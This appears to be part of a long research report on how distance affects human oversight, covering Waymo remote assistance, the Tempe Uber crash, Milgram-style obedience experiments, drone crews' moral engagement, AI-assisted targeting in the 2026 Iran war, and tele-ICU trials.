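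The question was so specific that the assistant didn't have to work out why the car needed help. But the assistant may not have seen the bus pull up or the Waymo car stop for it, either of which would have strongly suggested that the answer was yes. A short replay might have helped, or a message saying that the car had stopped because it had probably detected a school bus.

Waymo says that its cars can reject bad advice, but Markey's office argues that this case casts doubt on that claim. A car asks for help when it is unsure, which is when it has the least basis for overruling the answer. In Austin, the car was right to stop, and the human's answer made the outcome worse. A rule that the car should stay put whenever its sensors still detect a possible school bus would have been safer, though it would cause some needless waiting.

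Five human drivers with a direct view of the road also passed the same bus, so putting a person in the car would not have guaranteed the right decision. Those drivers may have seen the signals and ignored them, or not known the law, so their behavior is weak evidence of how well they could see.

The remote assistant's answer may also be only part of a wider problem. Waymo had updated its cars' software by mid-November 2025, two months before this incident, to stop them from passing school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known violations happened after the update. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety, opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix had worked. Austin's school district alone had documented 19 violations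 by the time of the original recall. Without knowing how many of these cases involved an assistant, nobody can say how much of the problem comes from remote advice and how much from the software.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, the automated system was driving and a safety driver was on board. This overseer had a direct view, no transmission delay and the controls within reach, but investigators concluded that the driver had been looking at a phone.

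According to Mutzenich and colleagues, the system took 6 seconds to recognize the pedestrian and determined only 1.3 seconds before the crash that it needed to brake hard. An attentive driver might have used those seconds to brake or steer. A remote assistant who joined when the system first had trouble would probably have been too late, because people needed at least 7 seconds of video just to reproduce the layout of the traffic. An on-site overseer has an advantage in an emergency like this, but only while paying attention.

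The safety driver also had a passive role, which makes the out-of-the-loop problem more likely. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) adds that a hazard then suddenly places heavy demands on the overseer. Moving the overseer to a control center would not help if the job were still to watch an uneventful road. Waymo's assistants avoid some of this because they at least know to look when a car sends a question. But this works only if the car detects that it needs help, and in Tempe the system detected the danger too late for anyone to respond.

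Mutzenich and colleagues also mention a proposal to collect human judgments about difficult situations in advance and store them where the car can use them immediately. Its supporters claim this could have prevented the Tempe crash. The car would not have to wait for a person to understand the scene, but it would have to match the scene to the right stored judgment, and the system in Tempe was slow to recognize what was in front of it.

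## Laboratory experiments on distance and willingness to do harm

Since the early 1960s, psychologists have studied how distance affects people's concern for others, mostly by giving participants a chance to hurt someone and varying how far away the victim is. Experiments on remote driving don't measure this concern, only what people can see and do from afar. Participants in the psychology experiments do the harm themselves instead of overseeing it, so the results are only indirect evidence about oversight. But experimenters can randomly assign people to be near or far, which hospitals and robotaxi companies seldom do.

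### Milgram's two distances

Stanley Milgram ran the best-known of these experiments, most of them at Yale University, between August 1961 and May 1962. Each participant played a "teacher" in what seemed to be a study of memory. An experimenter told the teacher to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, and to raise the voltage by one switch each time, up to the thirtieth switch at 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter urged them to go on.

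Milgram's best-known result is that about 63% of teachers continued to the maximum shock, but he ran 23 versions of the experiment, and the results varied widely. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, confirmed the counts from the original handwritten data sheets. The table lists the versions that changed how far the teacher was from the learner or the experimenter. In the last two, the learner was in another room and cried out, so the second row is the right comparison.

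| Arrangement | Teachers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in another room, silent | 26 of 40 |
| Learner in another room, crying out | 25 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves but can be phoned | 9 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves but can be phoned, with recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |

Fewer teachers went to the end when the learner was close. Hearing the learner through a wall made no visible difference, which counts against the idea that adding sound to a remote link will make overseers care more. Sending the experimenter away reduced the number who went to the end at least as much as bringing the learner into the room did.

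With 40 people in each group, some of these gaps could be chance. Milgram ran one version twice with different actors, which gives a rough idea of how much the results vary. The first time, 26 of 40 people went to the end, and the second time 20 did. Since a gap of six can arise between groups treated almost identically, the gap of four between the same-room and held-hand versions is weak evidence of a real difference. The drops from 25 to 12 and from 25 to 9 are much harder to dismiss as chance.

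Haslam and colleagues reduced this problem by pooling 21 versions, with 740 participants. They coded each version for 14 features and used logistic regression to estimate each feature's effect with the others held constant. Both distances had an independent effect. The coefficient for an absent experimenter was −1.14, so the odds of going to 450 volts were about a third as high (e^−1.14 ≈ 0.32). A teacher with a 62.5% chance of going to the end would have had about a 35% chance with the experimenter away.

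Pooling the results can't correct flaws in how Milgram ran the experiment. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often departed from the script and added arguments for continuing. He had less opportunity to do this after leaving the room, so part of the effect may come from weaker persuasion rather than distance. Many participants also doubted that the shocks were real. If they doubted more when the learner was behind a wall than when he sat beside them, that doubt explains some of the apparent effect of distance from the victim.

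One version of the experiment suggests that the relationship between teacher and learner can matter more than physical distance. When the learner was a friend or relative in another room, only 3 of 20 teachers (15%) went to 450 volts, half the rate among teachers who held a stranger's hand to the plate.

A much weaker bond may have a weaker effect. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), half of the 80 participants taught the learner the material before testing them, while the other half only tested them. Nine of the 40 who had taught refused to go as far as 150 volts, compared with four of the 40 who hadn't. That difference could be due to chance, but the experimenter also had to urge on those who had taught more often, a statistically significant difference. These results give some support to embedded oversight, since people who work together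 usually get to know each other. They also suggest that a remote overseer could gain some of the same benefit by dealing with the same people every week.

### Randomizing both distances

Milgram ran his versions one after another over ten months, so they may have differed in ways that had nothing to do with distance. He also never put the participant and learner in the same room while the experimenter sat elsewhere. Doliński and Grzyb (2024) addressed both problems in *Obedience to authority as a function of the physical proximity*. They randomly assigned 160 people to four room layouts, with 20 women and 20 men in each. The layouts covered every combination of the experimenter and the learner being inside or outside the participant's room. For ethical reasons, they ended each session at the tenth switch, marked 150 volts.

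Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) reports that 69 of 80 people followed every order when the experimenter was in the room, compared with 59 of 80 when the experimenter was elsewhere. With the learner in the room, 57 of 80 followed every order, compared with 70 of 80 when the learner was elsewhere. Both effects are in the same direction as Milgram's but smaller, at about 13 and 16 percentage points. The first is borderline, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty.

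Doliński and Grzyb explain the pattern as a conflict between not wanting to hurt the learner and not wanting to let down the experimenter, who has prepared the study and paid participants for coming. In their account, participants find it harder to disappoint whichever of the two is in the room with them.

*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* reports that Künstler's analysis of the versions of Milgram's experiment fits this account. An average of about 55% of participants went to the end in versions where stopping meant a direct clash with the experimenter, compared with only about 11% where they could stop without one. Much of what looks like obedience may be reluctance to argue with someone a few feet away.

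Distance from the people affected, then, makes it easier for an overseer to go along with harm, while distance from the boss makes it easier to refuse. A central team can be hundreds of kilometers from the patients or passengers and across the room from its manager. Doliński and Grzyb found the most obedience when the authority was nearby and the victim was far away, with participants pressing more than 9.8 of the ten switches on average. The resident nuclear inspectors are closer to the opposite arrangement, because they work at the plant but are not employed by it.

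The evidence for that comparison is limited, though, because the experimenter in the next room was still in charge, and none of these studies varied who employed the participants or who could fire them. Organizational distance from the people giving orders might have the same effect as physical distance, or a much larger one. The benefit of distance also depends on the orders being bad. In one version of Milgram's experiment, the experimenter told the teacher to stop while the learner insisted on continuing, and all 20 teachers stopped. An overseer whose manager wants problems caught may do better with that manager nearby.

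Stopping at 150 volts also limits the findings, because it leaves out the upper two-thirds of the switches, and the four layouts might have compared differently at higher voltages. Across all four, 128 of 160 people followed every order, so distance only modestly influenced a strong general tendency to comply. All of this evidence comes from a single kind of experiment, in which a stranger in authority gives orders for about an hour, whereas overseers have careers and routines and know their managers.

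### Separating distance from the view

Moving the victim from the next room into the participant's room shortens the distance by a few meters and also lets the participant see the victim. Milgram's design doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. An experiment with ladybugs comes closer to doing so.

The psychologist Abraham Rutchick thought of the experiment in 2009, when drone strikes were increasingly in the news. According to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*, he and his colleagues showed 317 students a fake machine that appeared to grind up ladybugs but killed none. They gave each student ten ladybugs in clear capsules and told them to kill at least two to test the machine. The students could kill the rest if they liked. Some sat two feet (about 60 centimeters) from the machine, while others watched and listened over a video link.

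Students in the same room as the machine killed fewer than those on the video link. But CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017) reports that it made little difference whether the remote students believed the machine was elsewhere in California, where the experiment took place, or thousands of kilometers away in Virginia. This second comparison isolates distance unusually well, because both remote groups had the same picture, the same sound and the same freedom to stop. Rutchick and colleagues concluded that the effect was "driven more by psychological remoteness than spatial distance".

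This result fits the stand-in view, but imperfectly. Students on the video link could see and hear the machine, but they still behaved differently from the students beside it. The study doesn't show whether a better link might have removed this difference or whether being in the room conveys something that no link can. Reluctance to kill an insect also may not work like reluctance to hurt a person.

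The students who killed more also reported fewer negative emotions. But the students chose how many to kill, so those who minded least may have carried on longest. The correlation therefore does not show that killing from afar numbs people.

Köbis, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions*, kept distance constant and varied only whether a partner's face was clear or blurred. In three online experiments with about 200 people each, participants repeatedly divided two dollars between themselves and the partner. They saw a photograph of the partner in the first two experiments and had a 30-second video call with the partner before deciding in the third. One of the decisions counted for real money.

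Participants gave blurred partners 14 cents less in the first experiment, 29 cents less in the second and 17 cents less in the third. Overall, blurring made people about 15% more selfish. Everyone was at a remote computer, so physical distance can't explain the difference. The result is relevant to content moderators, some of whom blur disturbing images to protect themselves, although moderators have no money at stake in their decisions.

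Blurring the partner's face had no consistent effect when participants could gain nothing themselves. Köbis and colleagues tested this by having participants divide two dollars between the partner and the World Food Programme. In the first experiment, blurring made no clear difference. In the second, the charity got about 20 cents more when the partner's face was blurred, and in the third it got about 23 cents less. Köbis and colleagues suggest some possible reasons, such as a feeling of obligation after a live conversation, but say they have no convincing explanation.

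Most overseers resemble players in the second game more than players in the first. A remote nurse who decides which of two patients to look at gains nothing from either choice, and the evidence on whether a blurred view would change that choice is contradictory. The selfish game fits overseers who benefit from ignoring a problem, perhaps because each intervention means paperwork or a missed target.

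People may also differ in how they respond to a remote link. In a laboratory experiment on medical treatment decisions, Lee, Fruchter and Dabbish (2015) found that making the decisions through technology changed what people decided, but the effect depended on how participants saw themselves in relation to others. If that holds more widely, an average effect of distance could hide a large effect on some overseers and none on others.

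### Judgments about near and far

Some studies examine people's moral judgments rather than their behavior. In *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation*, the psychologists Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann (2013) tested whether people feel less obliged to help strangers who are far away. Someone near an emergency usually also learns of it more directly, can do more about it, and is more likely to belong to the same group as the victim. In five experiments that separated distance from these factors, distance did not affect people's judgments of how strongly someone was obliged to help.

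PsyPost's *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* reports a conflicting result from research on hypothetical cases in which a person must decide whether to harm some people for a greater overall benefit. Participants were more willing to accept the harm when it seemed farther away, even when the required action was the same. They tended to choose the option they expected to find less distressing, and closeness made the negative emotions stronger.

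The two findings can both be true because one concerns helping and the other concerns harming. Pushing a button that kills someone nearby may be horrible in a way that failing to help them is not. Oversight is more like helping, since the overseer's job is to protect people from something already under way. Nagel and Waldmann's result is therefore more relevant, and it favors the stand-in view. But people who say distance makes no difference to their duty might still be slower to act on that duty from far away, and neither line of research measured that.

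### Does distance make people think abstractly?

Construal level theory is a long-standing psychological explanation for why distance might dull moral engagement. It holds that people think about things more abstractly when those things are far away, distant in time, unlikely, or connected with people unlike themselves. According to the theory, people are more likely to think of a patient as a case of low blood pressure, rather than as a frightened person with cold hands, if the patient is in another city instead of the next bed. Hundreds of published experiments have tested its predictions.

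The basic effect now looks very small, if it exists at all. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, organized 78 laboratories to test it on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. The 2,973 people in the test of spatial distance imagined activities either nearby or far away, then chose a concrete or an abstract description of each one, such as "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house" for locking a door.

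On average, people picked the abstract description in 8.31 of 13 choices when the activities were near and 8.41 when they were far. The difference was 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.11), compared with 0.55 in the original study. The manipulation seems to have worked, because participants from the other tests rated one location as clearly farther away than the other. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.04 would take almost 19,000 people, and the typical earlier experiment had 70.

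The effect of distance in time was also small, at 0.08 compared with 0.92 in the original study. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) summarizes a separate project that repeated 20 randomly selected studies from this literature with much larger samples. Of those 20 studies, 19 failed to replicate.

This doesn't undermine the Milgram or ladybug results. Calderon and colleagues measured how people describe actions, not whether they would hurt anyone, and deliberately left the theory's predictions about behavior for others to test. But the failure removes a popular reason for expecting physical distance alone to make overseers callous. If distance weakens moral engagement, it probably does so through what people see and hear, whom they know, and who is watching them.

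### From doing harm to stopping it

Nearly all the participants in these experiments caused the harm themselves, whereas an overseer more often watches a machine or another worker cause it. In one of Milgram's versions, which is closer to an overseer's situation, the participant only read out the questions while an actor posing as another participant pressed the switches. Of 40 participants, 37 continued to 450 volts, compared with 25 when participants pressed the switches themselves and heard the learner crying out in another room. Participants were more likely to continue when someone else pressed the switches than when they did it themselves at any of the distances Milgram tried.

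These 37 people were still helping, and they may have doubted that they could stop the person at the switches. They were doing the kind of divided work that Bandura worries about.

Milgram's experiments also differ from oversight in that a teacher could end the harm by doing nothing, whereas an overseer has to act to stop it. The experimenter's absence made it easier for teachers to stop, but a boss's absence might make it easier for an overseer to let an alert pass, because in both cases there is less pressure to act. The finding about distance from authority therefore can't be applied to oversight without a test in which stopping the harm takes effort.

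Permission to stop may not be enough to make people stop either. In the 2025 experiment on teaching and testing, the researchers told participants at least three times that they could leave whenever they wanted and keep their payment. Of the 40 who only tested the learner, 36 still pressed all ten switches. An overseer with a stop button and written authority to use it could be just as reluctant to stop the work, particularly with a manager in the room who expects it to continue.

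The experiments also don't test the steps that come before a decision, such as noticing a problem. Participants knew what the switches were supposed to do, and in most versions they could hear from the learner's cries that something was wrong, so they only had to decide whether to continue. A remote overseer may first have to find the problem among a hundred patients or vehicles, and no obedience experiment shows how moral engagement affects how hard people look.

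Colleagues had one of the largest effects in Milgram's experiments. When two other teachers, both actors, refused to continue, only 4 of 40 participants went to 450 volts, even though the experimenter was present and urged them on. This result gives central teams a reason to want some colleagues nearby, despite the concerns raised by research on bystanders, provided that one of them is willing to object first.

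## Drone crews: moral engagement at a distance

The volunteers in the laboratory experiments made one choice about a stranger, but armed drone crews make such choices for years, about people thousands of kilometers away whom they may have watched for weeks. If physical distance dulls moral engagement, the effect should be visible in these crews.

In the interview *There is a spectrum of responses to killing far-off enemies* (Brookman-Byrne, 2020), Peter Lee explains how British crews divide the work of operating the Reaper, a drone the size of an ordinary aircraft. The pilot flies the drone and fires its weapons. The sensor operator runs the camera and guides the weapon onto the target. The mission intelligence coordinator helps make sure they are watching or hitting the right people. According to *Drone crews and moral engagement* (Lee, 2017), commanders and lawyers must authorize every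 strike, but the pilot makes the final decision. The crew is therefore also an overseer, as the last check on a decision that others have already approved.

### Why drones looked like the clearest case

In Bandura's theory, people normally hold back from cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it. His eight mechanisms switch off that self-condemnation. Besides slang, divided responsibility and unseen results, they include claiming a worthy purpose, comparing the act with something worse, denying that the victims are fully human, and blaming them for what happened.

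His examples come from the American drone program, where a "signature strike" is an attack on unidentified people whose behavior fits a profile of militants. Officials often counted everyone who died in a strike as an enemy unless someone later proved otherwise. One former operator said that crews went after cell phones, hoping the right person was holding them. Defenders compared drones with bloodier ways of fighting and concluded that drones were humane.

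Other critics feared that crews who see silhouettes on a screen instead of people would kill too easily and too often. Enemark calls this the "video-game problem" in *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury*, and notes that the few crew members who had spoken publicly mostly rejected the comparison to video games. In October 2001, Scott Swanson became the first person to carry out an airstrike from another continent with an armed drone. Thirteen years later, he wrote that he could still see a body tossed in the air like a rag doll.

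The critics were combining at least three things: a distance of thousands of kilometers, the video link, and a bureaucracy that divides up responsibility. Bomber crews also work within such a bureaucracy, so only the distance and the video link set drone crews apart from them.

### A target watched for weeks

Lee, a former Royal Air Force chaplain, at first shared the assumption that drone crews must be morally disengaged. In 2016 he spent several weeks with the two British Reaper squadrons, one in Nevada and one in Lincolnshire, and sat behind crews as they killed people in Iraq. By the time he finished his book on the subject, he had interviewed 45 serving crew members, 21 former members, and 24 spouses and partners.

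The crews described an intimacy with the people they watched. One pilot told Lee about following a man for weeks, learning when he ate and prayed, and watching him play with his children. After a strike the drone stays overhead, so the crew also watches the family receive the body. Eighteen hours after getting home from helping on a three-day school trip, a sensor operator whom Lee calls Simmo was at work watching a prisoner being beheaded, unable to intervene. *Reaper Distance Paradox and Remote Air Operations* (Lee, 2019) quotes another crew member who had killed from both a conventional aircraft and a Reaper, and was surprised to have the same dry mouth and sick feeling with each.

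Reactions varied widely. One man said killing had become "very, very normal", and only later thought about what that meant. Another, whose first shot left a Taliban fighter maimed, could not carry out another strike. Only a handful claimed the work had not affected them, and the spouses of two of them laughed at the claim. The spouses' reactions are a useful check because crew members have reasons to describe themselves as caring people.

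Lee calls himself a cautious advocate of armed drones, and he worked with official permission. The crews he interviewed also operated under strict rules against civilian deaths. Bandura replied that American drones often struck suspected terrorists in countries with no American troops on the ground, where it was harder to know who the people on screen were. They also disagreed about what the interviews meant. A sensor operator had told Lee that Islamic State fighters were "the easiest enemy I will ever fight against", because of what they did to gay men and Yazidi women. Lee considered this a legitimate moral comparison, while Bandura considered it a way of dehumanizing the enemy.

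Lieutenant Colonel Joseph Campo, an American who had flown both fighters and drones, collected evidence on whether the camera itself creates the intimacy. He interviewed 111 crew members from 13 squadrons, all of whom had killed someone with a drone. Of those he asked, 84% said they felt mentally engaged in combat despite the distance, and all 111 rejected the comparison with a video game.

But the two features that Blair and House believe create closeness, a sharp picture and long watching, made no measurable difference. Crews with high-definition video noticed more gore than they had with the older cameras, but did not report reacting differently. Those who had tracked a target for a long time reacted much like those who had not, and all of them denied forming any personal connection with the person they killed. Crew members may not have wanted to admit such feelings to a senior officer,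 and perhaps even the older video was clear enough to create closeness. Still, like Milgram's result with cries through a wall, this gives some reason to doubt that better cameras produce more concern.

Campo's own explanation is that seeing a death on a screen is different from being responsible for one. His crews could watch archived videos of other people's strikes whenever they liked, apparently without much effect.

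One of his headline figures is that 94% of the crew members had a psychological response to their first kill, but he counted any significant response, including a wish to become a better aviator. When he asked how the kill had changed their thinking about the job, 76 of the 111 described a positive change and 7 a negative one.

### What distress can and cannot show

Lee sees trauma among drone crews as a sign that they are morally engaged. The US Air Force has measured this trauma several times, mainly by looking for symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

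In *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators*, Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 crew members anonymously, and 47 of them (4.3%) reported symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD. The paper compares this rate with 10–18% among military personnel returning from deployment. The crews' rate is also not far above the 3.5% of American adults who have PTSD in any given year, although the two figures were measured differently. About half of the crew members did not take part, and nobody knows whether they had more or fewer symptoms.

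Medical records give a lower figure, with fewer than 1% of drone operators diagnosed. But they allow a fairer comparison, because researchers can look up people who do similar work at different distances. According to Psychiatric News' *Pilots Show Similar Mental Health Outcomes no Matter What Type of Aircraft* (2013), Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared all 709 drone pilots who served in the US Air Force from 2003 to 2011 with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. After adjustment, the two groups had similar rates of 12 mental health outcomes.

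Later findings are mixed. In *Remote Warfare with Intimate Consequences*, Norrholm, Maples-Keller and colleagues review several studies in which drone crews had more psychiatric symptoms than the crews of ordinary aircraft. They also describe Kieffer and Stahlman's analysis of air force personnel from 2003 to 2019, in which pilots of both drones and ordinary aircraft had fewer mental health problems than the rest of the air force, while other drone crew members had about as many as the rest. Pilots can lose their permission to fly if they are diagnosed, so their lower rates may partly reflect unreported symptoms.

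None of these rates measures moral engagement very well. Soldiers on the ground develop PTSD partly because someone is trying to kill them, so a lower rate among drone crews does not mean that the crews care less about their victims. A higher rate could reflect working conditions rather than greater concern. In the survey of 1,084 crew members, those who worked more than 50 hours a week were more likely to meet the criteria for PTSD. The most common complaints included poor sleep, irritability and trouble concentrating, which years of rotating shifts would also produce.

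Some events upset crews more than others. In *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria*, Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2019) studied 715 crew members who had witnessed at least one traumatic event in real time. About 6% met the criteria for PTSD, and the number of events in which bystanders died helped predict who did. Campo found the same pattern. Compared with first strikes, missions in which friendly troops were in danger were about three times as likely to produce reports of a negative emotional response, and missions in which a strike killed, or nearly killed, someone it should not have were about seven times as likely.

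The newest study, *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, 2026), looks directly at moral injury, meaning lasting distress from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's own moral beliefs. It used questionnaires from about 380 drone personnel. Events that involved noncombatants or a sense of responsibility had the strongest links with moral injury. Support from leaders also mattered, mainly for feelings of betrayal.

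These results count against the video-game thesis. If the crews had stopped seeing their targets as human, they should not have cared much whether a missile killed a fighter or a bystander, but they evidently did care. But the results fit Bandura's account better than Lee implies in replying to it. Bandura notes that pilots were not distraught about killing combatants, for which they had a moral justification, and that images of dead women and children haunted them.

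The distress also tends to come too late to help anyone. Norrholm and colleagues describe a sensor operator they call Tom, whose crew had watched a man for several weeks before receiving permission to destroy his farmhouse. After the missile hit, a wounded man ran out carrying a motionless toddler. Tom developed nightmares and severe guilt, and avoided children's birthday parties. His guilt shows that he was morally engaged, but it came after the strike.

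People can suffer even when they have no decision to make. Jane, another of Norrholm and colleagues' patients, reviewed recordings of drone missions to find out what had gone wrong. She developed PTSD, and at first didn't believe the diagnosis because she had "just watched videos".

Colon Rivera and colleagues also raise the possibility that people with the most morally injurious experiences are more likely to leave. If so, surveys of serving crews underestimate the damage. The job would also gradually lose some of the people it troubled most, and these may be the people an overseer's employer should most want to keep.

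### Who holds fire

Moral engagement improves oversight only if engaged crews stop more of the strikes that ought to be stopped. There is some evidence that crews do stop strikes. Lee says that British pilots can refuse a shot, and that crews can abort a strike while the missile is in the air, for example if a civilian drives into the blast zone. He also says that British crews have regularly refused shots that might have killed civilians, but he gives no count.

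Twenty-two of Campo's crew members described times when they delayed a strike or refused to fire because something "did not feel right". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not Playing Around* adds that the crews had already received authority to fire. These 22 were more than a third of the people he asked about it, so he must have asked fewer than 66 of the 111. All 22 firmly believed that they had prevented unintended deaths or damage.

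They may well have been right, but Campo had only their word for it. He also interviewed only people who had killed, which excludes any crew member who refused every time. More importantly, nobody can work out a rate from these figures, because they omit how many times crews had permission to fire. A proper test would need that number, the number of refusals, and some later finding about who the people on the ground were, for both drones and crewed aircraft.

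Refusing to fire can also be a mistake. British crews who held fire to protect civilians sometimes had to keep watching while friendly soldiers came under sniper fire. A count of refusals alone would not show the danger to those soldiers.

The British refusals also can't be credited to moral engagement alone, because the crews had a rule against civilian casualties and clear authority to refuse. A crew that felt nothing for the people below but followed the rule would have refused many of the same shots. This somewhat supports the stand-in view.

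Campo's interviews suggest that social pressure can undermine that authority. Some crew members told him that a strike earned them "street cred". One recalled a pilot who announced at the start of a mission that he was "not a shooter". The crew member finished the flight but refused to fly with him again, saying that such people put soldiers on the ground at risk.

Eight of the 111 told Campo that they were uncomfortable with killing. Four had avoided a mission because of it, and two of those hid the reason by rearranging the flying schedule. The other four said they would still fire, out of duty or to avoid letting the squadron down. A psychologist at the Nevada base also told Campo that at least ten crew members had left flying duties over four years because of an aversion to killing.

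Campo rightly treats these cases as proof that distance has not numbed people, but opting out does not stop a strike. As one crew member put it, "If I don't do it, somebody else will have to." When a troubled overseer swaps shifts with an untroubled one, the strike goes ahead with less scrutiny.

### Three hours over Uruzgan

Before dawn on February 21, 2010, a Predator drone crew in Nevada began following three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. The crew's task was to help protect American special forces and Afghan troops on an operation a few kilometers away. Analysts in Florida watched the same video. After more than three hours, American helicopters fired on the vehicles and killed as many as 23 civilians.

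Major General Timothy McHale, who led the US military's investigation, found that the commander on the ground did not understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. He blamed poorly functioning command posts and the Predator crew, whose reporting he called "inaccurate and unprofessional". In his view, the crew ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. The convoy had turned away from the soldiers by the time of the strike. The analysts had reported seeing children, but the crew was skeptical, and the commander eventually heard about adolescents. After the missiles hit, the crew saw women and children on the screen.

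The crew was intent on protecting the soldiers, and that may have been part of the problem. Danger to friendly troops was among the things that most affected Campo's crews, and many of them got their satisfaction from keeping those troops safe. An overseer who is deeply engaged with one group of people can, for that reason, be too ready to see another group as a threat. Bandura's distinction between engagement in the mission and disengagement from the killing describes this well.

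Judgment was the first of the four links in the chain to fail. Watching for longer probably often improves judgment, but someone who already believes that a convoy is hostile can spend three hours collecting reasons to keep believing it. Major General James Poss, who oversaw the air force's own inquiry, told the Los Angeles Times that technology can give people a false sense that they see and know everything.

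Physical distance contributed, since any remote crew, including the one in Nevada, would have had to observe the vehicles through a camera. But it does not explain why the analysts' report of children had been weakened by the time it reached the commander. The people who had doubts, the people who described the scene and the person who made the decision were in different places and units. The helicopter crews were much closer to the convoy than anyone in Nevada, but they too relied on what others had told them when they fired.

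A single disaster can't show how often remote crews misread a scene, and investigators seldom write long reports on convoys that crews correctly leave alone. But Uruzgan does show that a crew can watch attentively for hours and still misread what it sees.

### Faster targeting and the school in Minab

AI-supported targeting can remove the hours of watching as well. Newsweek (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. That is about one target every 86 seconds. Many officers presumably shared the work, so each may have had longer per target, but still far less than the weeks a Reaper crew might spend on one man.

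One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press accounts citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude played in the strike.

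If the accounts of old intelligence are correct, the person who approved the strike may have had no way of knowing that there were children in the building, however conscientious they were and wherever they sat. Human approval is a useful check only if the approver has the time and current information to question the target. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by November 26, 2026, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the approver had either.

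## Remote intensive care: who acts, and whose advice is followed

Intensive care is a good place to study whether distant overseers change what happens to people and whether anyone follows their advice, because hospitals record which patients died, how ill they were on arrival and how long they stayed. Outcomes are harder to measure for drone crews, since a decision to hold fire leaves few measurable results and governments may argue for years about who died in a strike. Studies of remote intensive care cover well over a million patients, but their results conflict, and the most favorable studies tend to have the weakest designs.

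### Who has to notice, and who can act

Remote intensive care ranges from round-the-clock monitoring to a specialist who answers the phone.

In continuous monitoring, software reads each patient's vital signs and alerts the remote team when something looks wrong. The team can then check the trend in those signs, the scans and the drug record, and talk to people in the room by video. Medical Xpress' *Use of telemedicine for ICU patients not linked with improvement in survival* (2009) describes a workstation that offers all of this. If the problem is real, the remote doctor advises the bedside staff or, where the hospital allows it, orders a treatment.

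In scheduled rounds, a remote specialist joins the local team by video at a fixed time and reviews each patient. Nobody outside the hospital monitors the patients between rounds, so the local staff have to notice if a patient's blood pressure drops.

When a service only gives advice on request, local staff must notice the problem and decide that it is worth a call. Even a remote doctor who is excellent at judging problems can do nothing about the first of the four links.

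Whichever model a hospital uses, someone at the bedside has to give the drug or adjust the ventilator. A remote doctor therefore has to work through other people, whereas a remote driver controls the car directly.

### TELESCOPE

TELESCOPE, the largest randomized trial of remote care in intensive care units, tested scheduled rounds (Pereira, Noritomi and colleagues, 2024, *Effect of Tele-ICU on Clinical Outcomes of Critically Ill Patients*). The researchers recruited 30 units in Brazil where specialists did not routinely lead daily rounds, and randomly assigned half of them to have specialists lead daily rounds by video.

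Every weekday, a remote specialist met the local doctor, nurse and physiotherapist through a computer on a wheeled stand, with a camera the specialist could control. They discussed each patient's possible diagnoses and current problems and agreed on a plan to follow until the next round. The specialist also held a monthly meeting about the unit's performance, and the unit received written treatment protocols. Brazilian rules did not allow the specialist to treat patients directly, so the specialist did not prescribe drugs or give orders.

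The trial included 17,024 patients, 15,230 of them after the baseline period. Patients spent an average of 8.1 days in the units with remote rounds and 7.1 days in the others. After adjustment, stays were 8.2% longer with remote rounds, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.4% shorter to 23.8% longer. This is compatible with no effect, but it is good evidence against a large benefit. The researchers designed the trial to detect a cut of 1.5 days from an average of 8, or about 19%, and the most favorable end of the interval is a cut of about nine hours.

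Length of stay is an awkward measure, though. A patient who dies on the second day has a short stay, so saving that patient makes the average longer. Recovered patients may also stay longer because they have to wait for a bed on an ordinary ward.

Deaths are easier to interpret. According to Critical Care Reviews, 41.6% of patients with remote rounds died in hospital, compared with 40.2% of those without. More of the patients with remote rounds were on ventilators when they arrived, and after adjustment the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 1.12), slightly in favor of remote rounds. The interval runs from about four fewer deaths per hundred patients to two more, so TELESCOPE does not rule out a benefit that would matter a great deal to patients.

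The remote specialists made 151,723 recommendations, almost five for each patient on each round, and local teams accepted 74% of them. But patients' care hardly changed on the measures the researchers used. Patients were fed on 88.7% of days in both groups. Those on ventilators were awake or only lightly sedated on 36% of days in the group with remote rounds and 35% in the group without.

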